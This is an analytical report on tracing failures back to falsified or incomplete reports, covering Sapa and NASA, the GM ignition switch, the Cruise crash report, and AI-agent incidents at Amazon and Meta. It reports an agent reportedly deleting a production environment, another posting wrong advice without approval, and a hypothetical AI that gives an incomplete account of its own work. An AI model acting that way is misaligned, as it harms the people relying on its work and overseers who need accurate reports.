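Sapa Profiles pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud in May 2019, and the court sentenced it to three years' probation. It agreed to pay $34.1 million in restitution and to forfeit $1.8 million. It also settled civil claims for $34.6 million, but $23.6 million of this came from the restitution, so the settlement added $11 million. The total was $46.9 million.

Sapa admitted that its employees had falsified tests, but not that its metal had destroyed two satellites. The Justice Department recorded that the company disputed NASA's position, that the civil claims were still allegations except for the facts Sapa had admitted, and that nobody had determined liability. So no court ever tested NASA's account of the cause.

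Substantial evidence supports NASA's account. Flight data placed the Glory failure in a side rail, NASA identified Sapa's aluminium in that joint, and Sapa admitted falsifying results during the years when the contractor was buying it. The same kind of failure had also happened before. However, nobody recovered either joint, and the Glory board had considered a slumped rubber holder a possible cause. A supplier that falsified thousands of results would also have issued false certificates for many parts that worked, so finding one for a part that failed is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems. NASA's explanation is the best supported of those made public, but the causal link between the false certificates and the lost satellites is still an inference.

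### What the trace took

NASA put its loss at more than $700 million. The two boards gave mission costs of $209 million and $388 million, about $100 million less in total. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bad Day at Vandenberg* gave higher estimates in 2011, $273 million and $424 million, which add up to almost exactly NASA's figure. Sapa's payments equaled about 7% of that loss, and part of the money went to other customers. The payments were nearly seven times the sales that the lab's alterations had allowed.

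NASA also spent about $9 million investigating and assessing how Sapa's extrusions affected its operations, and the FBI worked on the case alongside investigators from NASA and the Defense Department. A water company would not spend nearly that much on pump 14, and it would be very unlikely to get the FBI involved.

Even with money and legal powers, investigators would have achieved less without physical and written evidence. The rockets transmitted measurements until after the fairings failed, and investigators could test similar joints in place of the ones on the ocean floor. Sapa's handwritten records also survived, some for well over a decade, with the changes still visible. If the plant had thrown them away, investigators might have shown that the metal was bad but never learned that somebody had known.

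Tracing the failures to Sapa led to changes in how it reported its work. The government excluded Sapa from federal contracts starting in September 2015, and Hydro says it spent more than $14 million on equipment to automate tensile testing across its North American plants. Automation gives employees fewer chances to change a number between the machine and the certificate. NASA still depends on certificates because it cannot retest every component, as its director for launch services explained in 2019.

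Other customers also benefited, including the Missile Defense Agency, which learned of the problem without having to trace a failure of its own. The agency had Sapa extrusions in the frangible joints of missiles built to intercept incoming warheads, and prosecutors alleged that the plant issued a false certificate for some of that metal on the same day it issued NASA's. Replacing the joints would cost about $15.3 million.

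Hundreds of other companies received falsified certificates over the 19 years, but the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement mentions no failures apart from the two rockets. Sapa's metal may have been good enough for most purposes. Some parts made from it may also have failed and been replaced without an investigation, because their owners had no telemetry and no reason to doubt the certificates.

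## The General Motors ignition switch: a decade of unexplained failures

Unlike most of Sapa's customers, who had no measurements from the parts that failed, General Motors (GM) had recordings from many of its crashed cars. It still took about a decade to explain why the airbags in some small models were not deploying. The cause was a weak ignition switch. GM had started fitting a stronger one in 2006 but kept the old part number, so its investigators believed the switch had never changed. AI played no part, so this case is again only a precedent.

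### How the switch disabled the airbags

An ignition key turns from "off" through "accessory", which powers things like the radio, to "run". A spring-loaded pin called a *detent plunger* holds the switch in "run". In GM's switch the plunger was too short to hold it firmly, so a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn it back to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that fires the airbags also lost power, so the front airbags might not open in a crash.

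GM admitted most of the facts in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres (N-cm) to move the switch out of "run". The supplier's tests of early versions in 2001 and 2002 repeatedly came back "Not OK". A stronger plunger would have added cost and delay and put pressure on other parts of the switch. The engineer in charge told the supplier to carry on. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) names him as DeGiorgio. GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

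That approval did not deceive DeGiorgio or the supplier, because both knew about the tests. A later entry in GM's records comes closer to an inflated report. According to a timeline in General Motors' internal slides, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), someone reported in October 2004 that a key might turn while driving. GM closed the issue without action under a code meaning "part met requirements". Whoever chose the code may never have seen the failed tests, in which case the entry was false but not inflated.

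### Stalls as an inconvenience

Customers and GM employees began reporting stalls almost immediately. Engineers treated a stall in a moving car as a matter of customer convenience, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. This determined who handled the problem, because GM had to report a safety defect to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days of finding it, while engineers could weigh the cost of repairing an inconvenience. They rejected the available fixes in 2005 because none was "an acceptable business case", and GM turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

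Because GM had decided that stalls were not a safety problem, the people reviewing them had little reason to ask what else stopped working when the engine did. Some employees had understood since 2001 that the airbags would lose power, but the reviewers in 2005 seem not to have realised this. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the affair for GM's board, noted in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that GM even had a committee of engineers from different vehicle systems who were supposed to catch such effects. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his complaint that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" without an identifiable decision-maker.

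In late 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin offering a small insert for the key. A senior manager in the product investigations group kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for that word wouldn't find the bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the insert.

NHTSA's reporting codes had no category for ignition switches, so reports of this defect were scattered further, across steering, electrical system, airbag, brakes and "unknown", according to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Splitting one fault over five categories leaves fewer cases in each, so the failures look more like bad luck.

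GM eventually brought its own scattered reports together in *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of slides it prepared around the end of 2013. The slides cover the Cobalt and two closely related Pontiacs.

| Reports by model year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag did not open | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Stalling complaints to NHTSA | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Other cases from a search of GM's safety data | 56 | 43 | 10 |
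| Key inserts supplied | 169 | 71 | 6 |
| All reports | 248 | 134 | 22 |
| All reports per 100,000 cars per year | 19.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 |

The 2005 cars had about three times the rate of airbag failures of the 2007 cars, and about fifteen times the rate when all reports are counted. Press coverage of the stalls in 2005 may have prompted some owners to complain, which would exaggerate the fifteenfold difference. GM found only three reports in total for the 2008 to 2010 models.

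The airbag failures were rare, at about one a year for every 210,000 cars, which made them easy to overlook. But the failure rate for 2005 models was higher than the rate at which GM had recalled some trucks in 2002 for a different airbag fault, so there were enough failures to act on.

### Drivers as the explanation

The crashes also had more obvious explanations. In November 2004 a passenger in an Ion died after the airbags failed to open, and the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide. Lawyers for the compensation fund that GM later set up found another possible factor, such as drink-driving or an unworn seat belt, in 61% of the claims they accepted, according to Autoblog (2015). Such a factor may well have contributed to a death, but it also gives an investigator a reason to stop before looking at the switch, much as the water company might end its inquiry with the technician who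 last greased pump 14.

The cars' recordings pointed to the switch in some failures but not in others. The Ion's airbag module couldn't record anything after losing power. In GM's list of 23 airbag failures in Cobalts and a related Pontiac, the module had recorded the ignition as "accessory" in 13 cases, "off" in one and "run" in eight, and one case had no record. Anyone who doubted that the switch was responsible could cite the eight "run" recordings.

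A police officer linked the ignition to the airbag failure after examining one crashed car. Two teenagers had died in the Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, and in February 2007 the officer reported that the ignition appeared to have been in "accessory", "preventing the airbags from deploying". An Indiana University study reached the same conclusion two months later and cited GM's bulletin. GM had the officer's report in its files, but nobody there had read it. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the officer's report in 2007, and neither noted the connection. NHTSA later conceded that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" such findings, as IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* reported.

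### How the part number misled the investigators

In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a new switch with a plunger only a millimetre or two longer. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured a torque of 9.24 N-cm in a 2005 switch and 17.57 N-cm in a new replacement. DeGiorgio directed that the part number stay the same, against normal GM practice. GM had changed the number after an earlier redesign, which fixed a different fault that stopped cars from starting. Because the number stayed the same this time, nobody could tell the old switch from the new one without taking it apart.

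GM began fitting the new switch in about November 2006, partway through the 2007 model year, and did nothing about the cars already on the road. An engineer tracking the airbag failures noticed that they seemed to stop after the 2007 models. In 2009 the engineer asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, and DeGiorgio said it had not.

In August 2011 GM assigned an investigator to the airbag failures. The records available to him supported an argument like this:

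1. The airbags failed in cars from the 2005 to 2007 model years but not in later ones.
2. The switches in all these cars had the same part number, so they were the same.
3. A part that is the same in both groups can't explain why only one group fails.
4. The cause is therefore probably something else, such as an electrical fault.

The reasoning is sound except for the second step, which led people away from the right answer. The investigator doubted that the switch was the cause and pressed electrical engineers to look for other causes.

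Physical evidence began to contradict the records in the spring of 2012. GM engineers were at a salvage yard investigating an electrical fault when one noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. They got a scale for weighing fish from a local bait shop and used it to measure the force needed to turn the key. In May a team returned with proper instruments and examined 44 cars. Most of those from 2003 to 2007 fell below the torque specification, but the torque readings rose partway through the 2007 model year.

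Earlier that year, the investigator had asked DeGiorgio about changes to the switch, and DeGiorgio had again denied any significant ones. Opening one early switch and one late switch would have settled the question, but nobody at GM did so, and meetings continued into 2013.

Keeping the same part number after a redesign mixes two groups that an investigator needs to compare, as does leaving an inspection report unlabelled. Once GM knew about the redesign and could separate old switches from new, it didn't need to wait for more crashes. It concluded from the salvage-yard measurements, with 99% confidence, that the two groups differed.

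GM did have information about the redesign. An engineer had mentioned the stronger plunger in a March 2007 note, but the note was part of an inquiry into another matter. Even after the supplier confirmed the change in 2013, one of GM's slides had two contradictory statements a line apart: that the switch's mechanical characteristics "were unchanged for all model years" and that GM had revised the switch to increase the torque.

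The new switch doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. The rate of reports had already fallen by more than half between the 2005 and 2006 models, which both had the old switch. GM also believed that four of the five airbag failures in 2007 models involved cars built after the changeover, although it was unsure of the date. Investigators would therefore have found some of the statistics confusing even if the part number had been correct.

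### Two switches in a lawsuit

A 29-year-old woman died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. Her family's lawyer argued that the ignition switch had slipped and cut the power steering. Nobody claimed that the airbag should have opened. The lawyer asked GM about changes to the switch's design, and GM denied making any that would affect its torque.

An expert working for the lawyer compared the switch from her car with a later one, a basic step that GM's investigators had failed to take, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. On 29 April 2013 the lawyer questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-rays of the two switches, in which the later one's plunger was clearly longer. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of a change, but the next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference.

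The lawyer had less data than GM, but he was trying to explain one crash and had the switch from it. He could also act without first explaining the difference between model years. As in the rocket case, examining the hardware revealed the cause after people who trusted the paperwork had missed it.

GM hired its own expert, who confirmed the finding by July, and settled the lawsuit for $5 million in August. In October the supplier sent documents showing that DeGiorgio had ordered the redesign. GM announced a recall in February 2014, seven years and ten months after the redesign and almost twelve years after DeGiorgio approved the original switch.

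### Concealment or a failure of tracing?

One objection is that GM knew about the defect and hid it, so the case shows dishonesty rather than difficulty in tracing failures. Anthony Foxx, then the US transportation secretary, said that GM "actively concealed the truth" (Michigan Public, 2015). How far the objection holds depends on who knew about the defect and when.

| When | Who | What they knew |
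|---|---|---|
| 2002 | DeGiorgio and the supplier | The switch turned too easily |
| June 2005 | Two GM safety executives | A driver's knee could turn off a Cobalt |
| April 2006 | DeGiorgio, the supplier and some other engineers | GM was changing to a stronger switch |
| Early 2011 | Some GM lawyers and engineers | Several airbag failures involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch |
| Spring 2012 | GM's safety director, a safety lawyer and investigators | The weak switch could disable the airbags |
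| Spring 2013 | DeGiorgio and, by his account, two supervisors | The old and new switches had different plungers |
| February 2014 | NHTSA and the public | GM was recalling the cars |

The objection is right from the spring of 2012 onward. GM admitted that some of its staff knew of a safety defect at that point and that it notified NHTSA roughly 20 months late. Employees kept the matter outside the normal recall process while assuring NHTSA that the process was prompt. In December 2013 GM was already trying to order hundreds of thousands of replacement parts, according to emails described by Insurance Journal (2014).

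During this period dealers also sold about 800 used cars with the old switch under GM safety certificates that covered the ignition system. These certificates are the clearest example of inflated reports in the case. GM stood behind them even though it knew about the defect. The dealers didn't know about it.

The evidence for the years before 2012 is more mixed. The manager who removed the word "stall" was hiding something, but he apparently did not know the defect could disable airbags. DeGiorgio has said he does not remember authorising the new switch or keeping the old part number. Even if he meant to hide the change, the investigators he misled still had to trace a failure they could not explain.

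Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but he chaired a law firm that represented GM, so his conclusion deserves some caution. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report a corporate defence and argued that he had left out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. GM's conduct supports part of this criticism. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. The faulty ignition switch could also cut power steering, so from then on GM had grounds for a recall even without knowing about the airbag failures.

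The timing of the deaths suggests that concealment after 2012 did not cause most of the harm. Of the 15 deaths that GM had acknowledged by 2015, 14 occurred before GM, by its own admission, knew of the safety defect. To prevent those deaths, someone would have had to classify the stalls correctly or trace the airbag failures sooner.

### What the recall and penalties changed

The recall began with about 700,000 cars and grew to 2.6 million. GM forfeited $900 million to the government, and its penalties and settlements had reached roughly $2 billion by September 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Fifteen employees left the company and GM disciplined five more.

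Once people knew what to look for, they connected many more crashes with the switch. GM at first counted 13 deaths. The compensation fund received 4,343 claims and accepted those for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). Neither figure is a reliable count of deaths the switch caused. GM had spent years missing the connection before it made its first count. The fund was meant to pay people quickly, so it made no technical evaluations and ignored any negligence by drivers.

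Some of the remedies addressed the points where tracing had failed. The settlement put an independent monitor in GM for three years, whose tasks included reviewing how GM passed engineering findings from lawsuits to the people who decide on recalls. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain* reported that GM also stopped letting one person order a part change alone. Mark Reuss, then GM's head of product development, said that Valukas had not examined other part-number changes. According to GM sources, uncertainty about such changes had already led the company to recall millions of other older vehicles.

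## The Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023: a wrong machine record and an incomplete company report

General Motors also owned about 79% of Cruise, a company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. A Cruise engineer needed just over six hours to work out what the car had done, and the company understood the software fault within about three weeks, whereas GM had needed a decade to explain its airbag failures.

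The car's software recorded a collision on the side of the car, although the woman had been in front of it. This record was an internal label that led to a wrong action. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, which people prepared, left out that the car had dragged her. Neither account was an AI system's inflated report of finished work.

Most of the public evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two firms' timelines and advised readers to assume that the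 firms had presented Cruise as favourably as they could.

### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman walked onto that crossing against the pedestrian signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

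| Seconds before (−) or after contact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
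| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel problem and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on at least one of her legs |

The police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit the woman too. But it also calculated that the car would have missed her if the software had ordered braking the moment she landed in its lane, instead of half a second later.

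Koopman pointed to earlier missed chances. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software also predicted paths on which she and the Nissan could collide, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way.

What happened after the first stop is less open to dispute. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

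### Why the wrong label moved the car

After a collision, the software estimated how serious the collision was, based partly on whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. It then selected a response, such as an emergency stop or, for less serious collisions, pulling over out of traffic.

The software located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The tracking relied on lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, and the car's body hid most of the woman from them. The sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, to which it responded by pulling over.

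A mapping error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the wrong label.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) stresses that the software lost track of the woman and in effect forgot her. Exponent found that failing to recognise her as a pedestrian did not cause the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The dragging resulted instead from an error about her location.

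That explains why the car pulled over under Cruise's rules, but Koopman also objected to the rules themselves. The car had probably just hit a person, and its software moved it again within a twentieth of a second, before anyone at Cruise's remote assistance centre could look. He suggested that criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic might have encouraged this design. Waiting briefly for a human to check would have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong label and the wrong map.

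The car's final stop also depended on a misdiagnosis. The woman's body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. Without that error, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

### How Cruise found the fault

Cruise contractors at the remote assistance centre in Arizona had evidence of the dragging almost at once, because they connected to the car while it was still moving. According to notes from later interviews, one saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either contractor, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

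A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos, but they did not reach the company's incident database until the early hours. The remote team had described the crash as a "minor collision", and the incident response team at first graded it as minor.

The car's full 45-second video from nine cameras was available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system sent no notice of it until 6:28, when all the car's other data had finished uploading. An engineer had already told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that data from the remote assistance centre showed the car moving forward, apparently with the woman underneath.

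Cruise then had to find out why the car had moved and whether it could happen again. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the company says it searched its past driving data and simulated similar crashes, finishing on 23 October. It recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still. Engineers could test a different response to the same crash, which nobody could do for pump 14. The filing's description of the remedy does not mention making cars wait for a human after hitting someone.

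The recall covered software going back to October 2021, so the fault may have been in use for two years. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before that night without injuring a pedestrian. Counting injuries would therefore have been a very slow way to find the fault, which one well-recorded crash was enough to reveal.

### The report that left out the dragging

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's leaders had video proving those stories wrong and spent much of the night trying to correct them. They were right about the Nissan, but this gave them a reason to talk about the Nissan driver's fault instead of what their own car did next. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

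By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. But press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. They had drafted that statement before they knew it was false, and they did not delete it until 13 October.

Cruise met NHTSA that morning and tried to play the full video, but the connection was poor and the video stopped before the dragging. Nobody from Cruise described the missing part. At 1:40 p.m. the company sent NHTSA the complete video. At 2:37 p.m. it filed a written report that left out the dragging, though NHTSA already had the video showing it.

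NHTSA's rules required the report to describe events before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted it later said he had not known about the dragging. But the deputy general counsel had to approve the report, and according to notes from a meeting that morning, she considered the car's movement the "biggest issue". Koopman points to internal messages showing that she and the communications director approved a draft that left out that movement. Reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" but did not discuss adding the dragging.

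A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and about the woman in particular. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the incident as well and filed a report stating that there were no updates.

If the paralegal counts as the author, his first report was false but not inflated, because he lacked the evidence. If the company counts as the author, the report nearly fits the definition of an inflated report, because it made a finished journey look safer than the company's own video showed.

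### How the omission came out

San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise. A city politician then told a Forbes reporter about it, and on 6 October Forbes published what seems to have been the first public account. NHTSA staff found the dragging by watching the video they had received. They raised it with Cruise on 13 October and three days later opened an investigation into this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians.

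The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits, said that Cruise had shown it a video ending at the first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Several Cruise employees remembered showing the full video, while one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video, perhaps with connection problems, but considered the dispute irrelevant because nobody at Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging.

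On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the way the car had behaved and the company's failure to disclose it, one ground for each false account. On 3 November, a month after the first report and at GM's urging, Cruise corrected its written account to NHTSA with a single sentence.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It also recorded second-hand accounts that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is strong evidence against the more innocent explanation. Cruise had also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

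Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The DMV's conditions for considering a new permit addressed the two false accounts more directly. Cruise had to explain the root cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and describe how it would provide complete data in future. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or safety chief approve every crash report, and that Cruise amend its reports as it learned more.

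### What an AI office worker's report would lack

Suppose an AI system reads a company's 300 supplier contracts in March and reports that none renews automatically. But four of the files failed to open, and the system's log shows the errors. In November one of those four contracts renews, and the company has to pay for another year of a service it no longer wants.

Several things that made the Cruise investigation fast would be missing:

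- **A failure that demands an explanation.** A badly injured woman under a car brought police, firefighters and reporters within hours. The unwanted contract might look like an ordinary missed deadline.
- **One obvious machine to examine.** Cruise knew which car to bring back to its garage. By November several employees and other software may have handled the list of contracts.
- **Independent recordings of the same moment.** The cameras and wheel sensors kept recording whatever label the software gave the collision, and their shared clock let engineers compare the label with the video. The contract system's log would show the files that failed to open, but it might not show whether the system had properly read the others.
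- **Prompt collection of the data.** The car automatically marked its collision video as high priority. Nothing in March would mark the contract log as important, and the company might delete it before November.
- **An outside body with power over the company.** In its consent order with Cruise, NHTSA sets out the duty to report certain crashes within a day, update the report on the tenth day and report important new information later. The DMV could demand video and suspend a permit. Nobody outside the company is likely to ask for the contract log.

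The report in the office case is easier to check because the four contracts still exist and someone can open them, whereas no one can rerun the events in the street. But someone must first suspect that the report is wrong. Cruise could rewrite its own software, while a company that buys an AI office worker would usually have to persuade the supplier to change it.

### Why similar cases are hard to find

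Recall and crash databases are an obvious place to look for breakdowns or injuries caused by an AI system's false report on inspection, maintenance or testing. But a search of the causes listed there would miss the software error in Cruise's recall filing, because the box for the cause of the defect reads "NR", for "not reported". Only the description of the defect says that the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision".

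The reporting rules leave a larger gap. NHTSA's order covers only certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. If an AI system falsely reported that it had checked an ordinary lorry's brakes, and the lorry later crashed because they failed, the order would not require anyone to report the crash. Even in its investigation of Cruise's robotaxis, NHTSA learned of only two of the four incidents from mandatory crash reports. It learned of the other two from public reports of cars getting too close to people on crossings. Finding no cases in these databases would therefore be weak evidence that false AI reports aren't causing physical failures.

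## Incidents at Amazon and Meta: AI involved, people blamed

Recall and crash databases don't cover failures inside a company's own computer systems. Outsiders usually learn of these from leaked documents, unnamed employees and the companies' replies. Three incidents at Amazon and Meta became public this way in February and March 2026, and the companies attributed each one to human error.

In the first incident, an AI agent reportedly took a wrong action, and in the other two, AI tools gave wrong advice. None of the three involved an inflated report, but they are still relevant to how failures are traced, because a company that relied on such a report would face the same choice between examining what the AI did and saying that an employee should have checked.

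### The deleted environment

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, uses and sells an AI coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had stopped working for 13 hours in mid-December. Four unnamed sources told the paper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire. An environment is the servers and settings that a program runs on.

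Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. The reports of a deletion and a 13-hour interruption therefore come from unnamed sources, while the access fault and the lack of inquiries are Amazon's own account.

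These accounts are compatible. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An agent could have deleted the environment because an engineer's account allowed it to.

The two sides also disagreed about an earlier disruption. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees said it involved Q Developer, Amazon's coding chatbot. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was about which division it happened in.

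### A week of failures on Amazon's shopping site

According to the Financial Times, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week in early March 2026. Most of the detail comes from internal documents that reporters saw. NDTV relayed Business Insider's account of the documents, while *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) draws on the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon replied in a post and through spokespeople.

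| Claim | Source of the claim | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| On 2 March, an outage partly triggered by Amazon's AI tool Q lost 120,000 orders | Leaked documents | One incident involved an AI tool, but its cause was "unrelated to AI" |
| On 5 March, a change that skipped the formal approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders | Leaked documents | "A software code deployment" caused the outage |
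| "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor in a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 | Leaked briefing note | None of the recent incidents involved AI-written code |
| Someone deleted the AI reference before the meeting | Press comparison of two versions of the note | Its post does not mention this |
| Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | Leaked email | There is no such rule |
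| For 90 days, two people must review changes to about 335 critical systems | Leaked documents | It denies new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools |

Amazon said that in the incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was probably the 2 March outage, though Amazon did not give a date in its post.

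Amazon's denial and the briefing note could both be accurate, because the denial covered outages in a single week and the note covered a trend over several months. The denial also doesn't rule out the two-reviewer rule, which, as described in the leak, applies to critical systems whether or not AI wrote the change.

The reason for the deletion is unknown. An editor may have been protecting Amazon's AI products, or may have removed a claim that the evidence didn't support. Either way, staff at a meeting about the causes of the outages were given one fewer suspected cause to consider. GM's bulletin similarly made a pattern harder to find by leaving out the word "stall".

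Some coverage also overstated AI's role. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions, without listing which, and that other outlets kept repeating false claims. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the senior-approval rule together with Amazon's denial, but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the rule as fact. *Governing AI Agents* also uses the six-hour checkout failure on 5 March as a lesson about AI, although the leaked documents attribute it to a change that bypassed the approval process. That outage lost about fifty times as many orders as the one the documents link to Q, so a reader who blamed AI for the whole week would probably be blaming it for most of the damage without evidence.

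### A wrong answer on Meta's forum

The Meta incident began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Information reported this sequence in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, based on internal messages and an incident report.

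Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to Futurism. Meta graded the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, under a notice identifying it as automated. The spokesperson said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". That is probably true, but it leaves out that the agent posted without approval. Better knowledge or other checks would also prevent nearly any failure that follows a false report. For example, the water company would have learned that the inspection was worthless if it had sent someone to feel the bearing on pump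 14.

The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the incident to the agent. Its AI-generated summary mentions the inaccurate advice and the missing approval but not the employee's decision to follow the advice. Someone counting causes would record an AI failure from that summary but a human failure from Meta's statement.

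### The case for Amazon's explanation

Amazon has a strong argument that the access fault was a root cause of the December interruption. With a narrower role, the engineer's account could not have deleted the environment, whatever Kiro tried to do.

It also made sense to fix the permissions first, because they would have let a faulty script or a tired engineer destroy the environment too. Narrowing them protects against all of these, even after Amazon replaces the model. Retraining Kiro would make a bad choice less likely, but removing the permission prevents Kiro from carrying it out. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not".

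Amazon blamed the engineer, but it says it also added mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use), although the event was small. Before that, AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, with no such review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

But Amazon also said it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved, and the access fault doesn't establish that. As an invented example, suppose engineers with excessive permissions wrongly delete an environment once in 10,000 changes, and an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. Any tool could then cause the outage, but using the agent would make it ten times as likely. Amazon would need to compare the actual rates to show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, and its statement doesn't do so.

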